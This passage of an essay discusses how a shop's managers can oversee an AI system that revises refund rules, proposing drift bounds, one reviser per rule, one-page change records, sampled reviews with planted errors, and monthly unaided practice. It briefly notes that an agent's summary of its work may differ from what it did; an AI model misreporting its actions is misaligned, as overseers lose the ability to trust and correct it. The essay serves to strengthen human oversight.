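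Skills can disappear from the whole organisation too. Managers often learn what makes a refund rule work by handling claims as new employees, and nobody gets that chance in a shop without clerks. There are early signs of something similar at Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires, and in an earlier study some engineers told Anthropic that junior colleagues were asking them fewer questions.

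Critics might reply that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent carries out a plan that people have to follow as it unfolds. That distinction is weaker for an AI system that revises rules, because a list of last week's rule changes is more like a page of search results than a plan in progress, and managers may well learn to read it. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that AI abilities change too quickly for people to catch up, and this fully applies to a shop that installs a new model every few months.

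Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people seldom study explanations closely, and that explanations can be wrong and sometimes increase trust the system hasn't earned.

### Bounds, records and samples

Defenders of a reviser can accept that its bounds also lag behind the operations, and still argue that people direct the desk if they can find out what the reviser has done and reject it while the results can still be undone. This argument holds only if the changes are small enough to contain, the records are clear enough to read, and the managers regularly test whether they agree with the new rules.

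The bounds should limit how far a rule can move from the last version that people approved. Limiting each step isn't enough. Suppose the agents pay missing-parcel claims under $50 without further proof, and the reviser may change that figure by 5% a day. After 21 days of maximum increases, it would be $139. A fixed range of $40 to $60 would keep the figure near $50 however many times the reviser changed it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises a related worry, that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into results nobody wanted.

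Tight bounds can also block correct revisions. Suppose the managers let the reviser add no more than $10,000 a day to refunds. After the carrier's change, paying the 600 honest customers $50 each would cost $30,000 a day, so the limit would block most of the right correction. The reviser should then have to suspend the affected refusals and call a manager. If the limit only stopped the reviser, the old rule would stay in force.

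Each rule also needs a single reviser. If the fraud and customer-service departments each had their own reviser, one could keep tightening a rule that the other kept loosening. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks with simulated users. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. When agents shared a budget, results improved if they had a designated leader and clearly stated priorities. The shop's managers would have to supply those priorities.

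A useful record of a change fits on a page and gives the old rule, the new one, the evidence for the change, and the number of claims it has affected. The shop should also keep the full logs, though nobody there will read them all. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing summaries with the raw logs, because an agent's account of its work may differ from what it did. They also suggest grouping related changes so that a reviewer can judge them together instead of approving them one at a time.

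The most direct test is to show the managers some of the revised rules and ask whether they endorse them. If they endorse all of 30 randomly chosen changes, they can be about 95% confident that they would reject fewer than one in ten of the rest. The sample should favour rules that decide many claims, and each rule should come with a few real cases and their true outcomes. Without those cases and outcomes, the managers might endorse the old missing-parcel rule, which looked reasonable on paper.

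Their endorsement means little if they approve whatever they see. Mitchell and colleagues offer two ways to check. Reviewers can write down their own answer before they see the AI's, so that it doesn't sway them, and somebody can plant known errors to find out how many they catch. The planted errors also allow a rough correction:

share of bad changes ≈ share rejected ÷ share of planted errors caught

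If the managers reject 2 of 30 real changes but catch only 6 of 10 planted errors, about 11% of the reviser's changes are probably bad, rather than the 7% they rejected. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones and that the managers never reject a good change. Mitchell and colleagues note that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and an employer could misuse the results to judge people's performance.

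Like audits, the samples have to come while staff can still reopen the claims. The managers could review seven or eight changes a week instead of 30 a month, which is the same amount of work. When they reject a change, staff should restore the last approved rule if it still works, or suspend the refusals if it doesn't. In either case, staff should also reopen the claims that the rejected rule decided.

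The managers also need practice for the shifts that the reviser can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. Once a month, the refund managers could call the customers behind a batch of recent claims and write a rule for those claims unaided. If their rule is worse than the reviser's, they will still have learned something about refunds. If they can no longer write one, the shop should narrow the reviser's bounds until they can.
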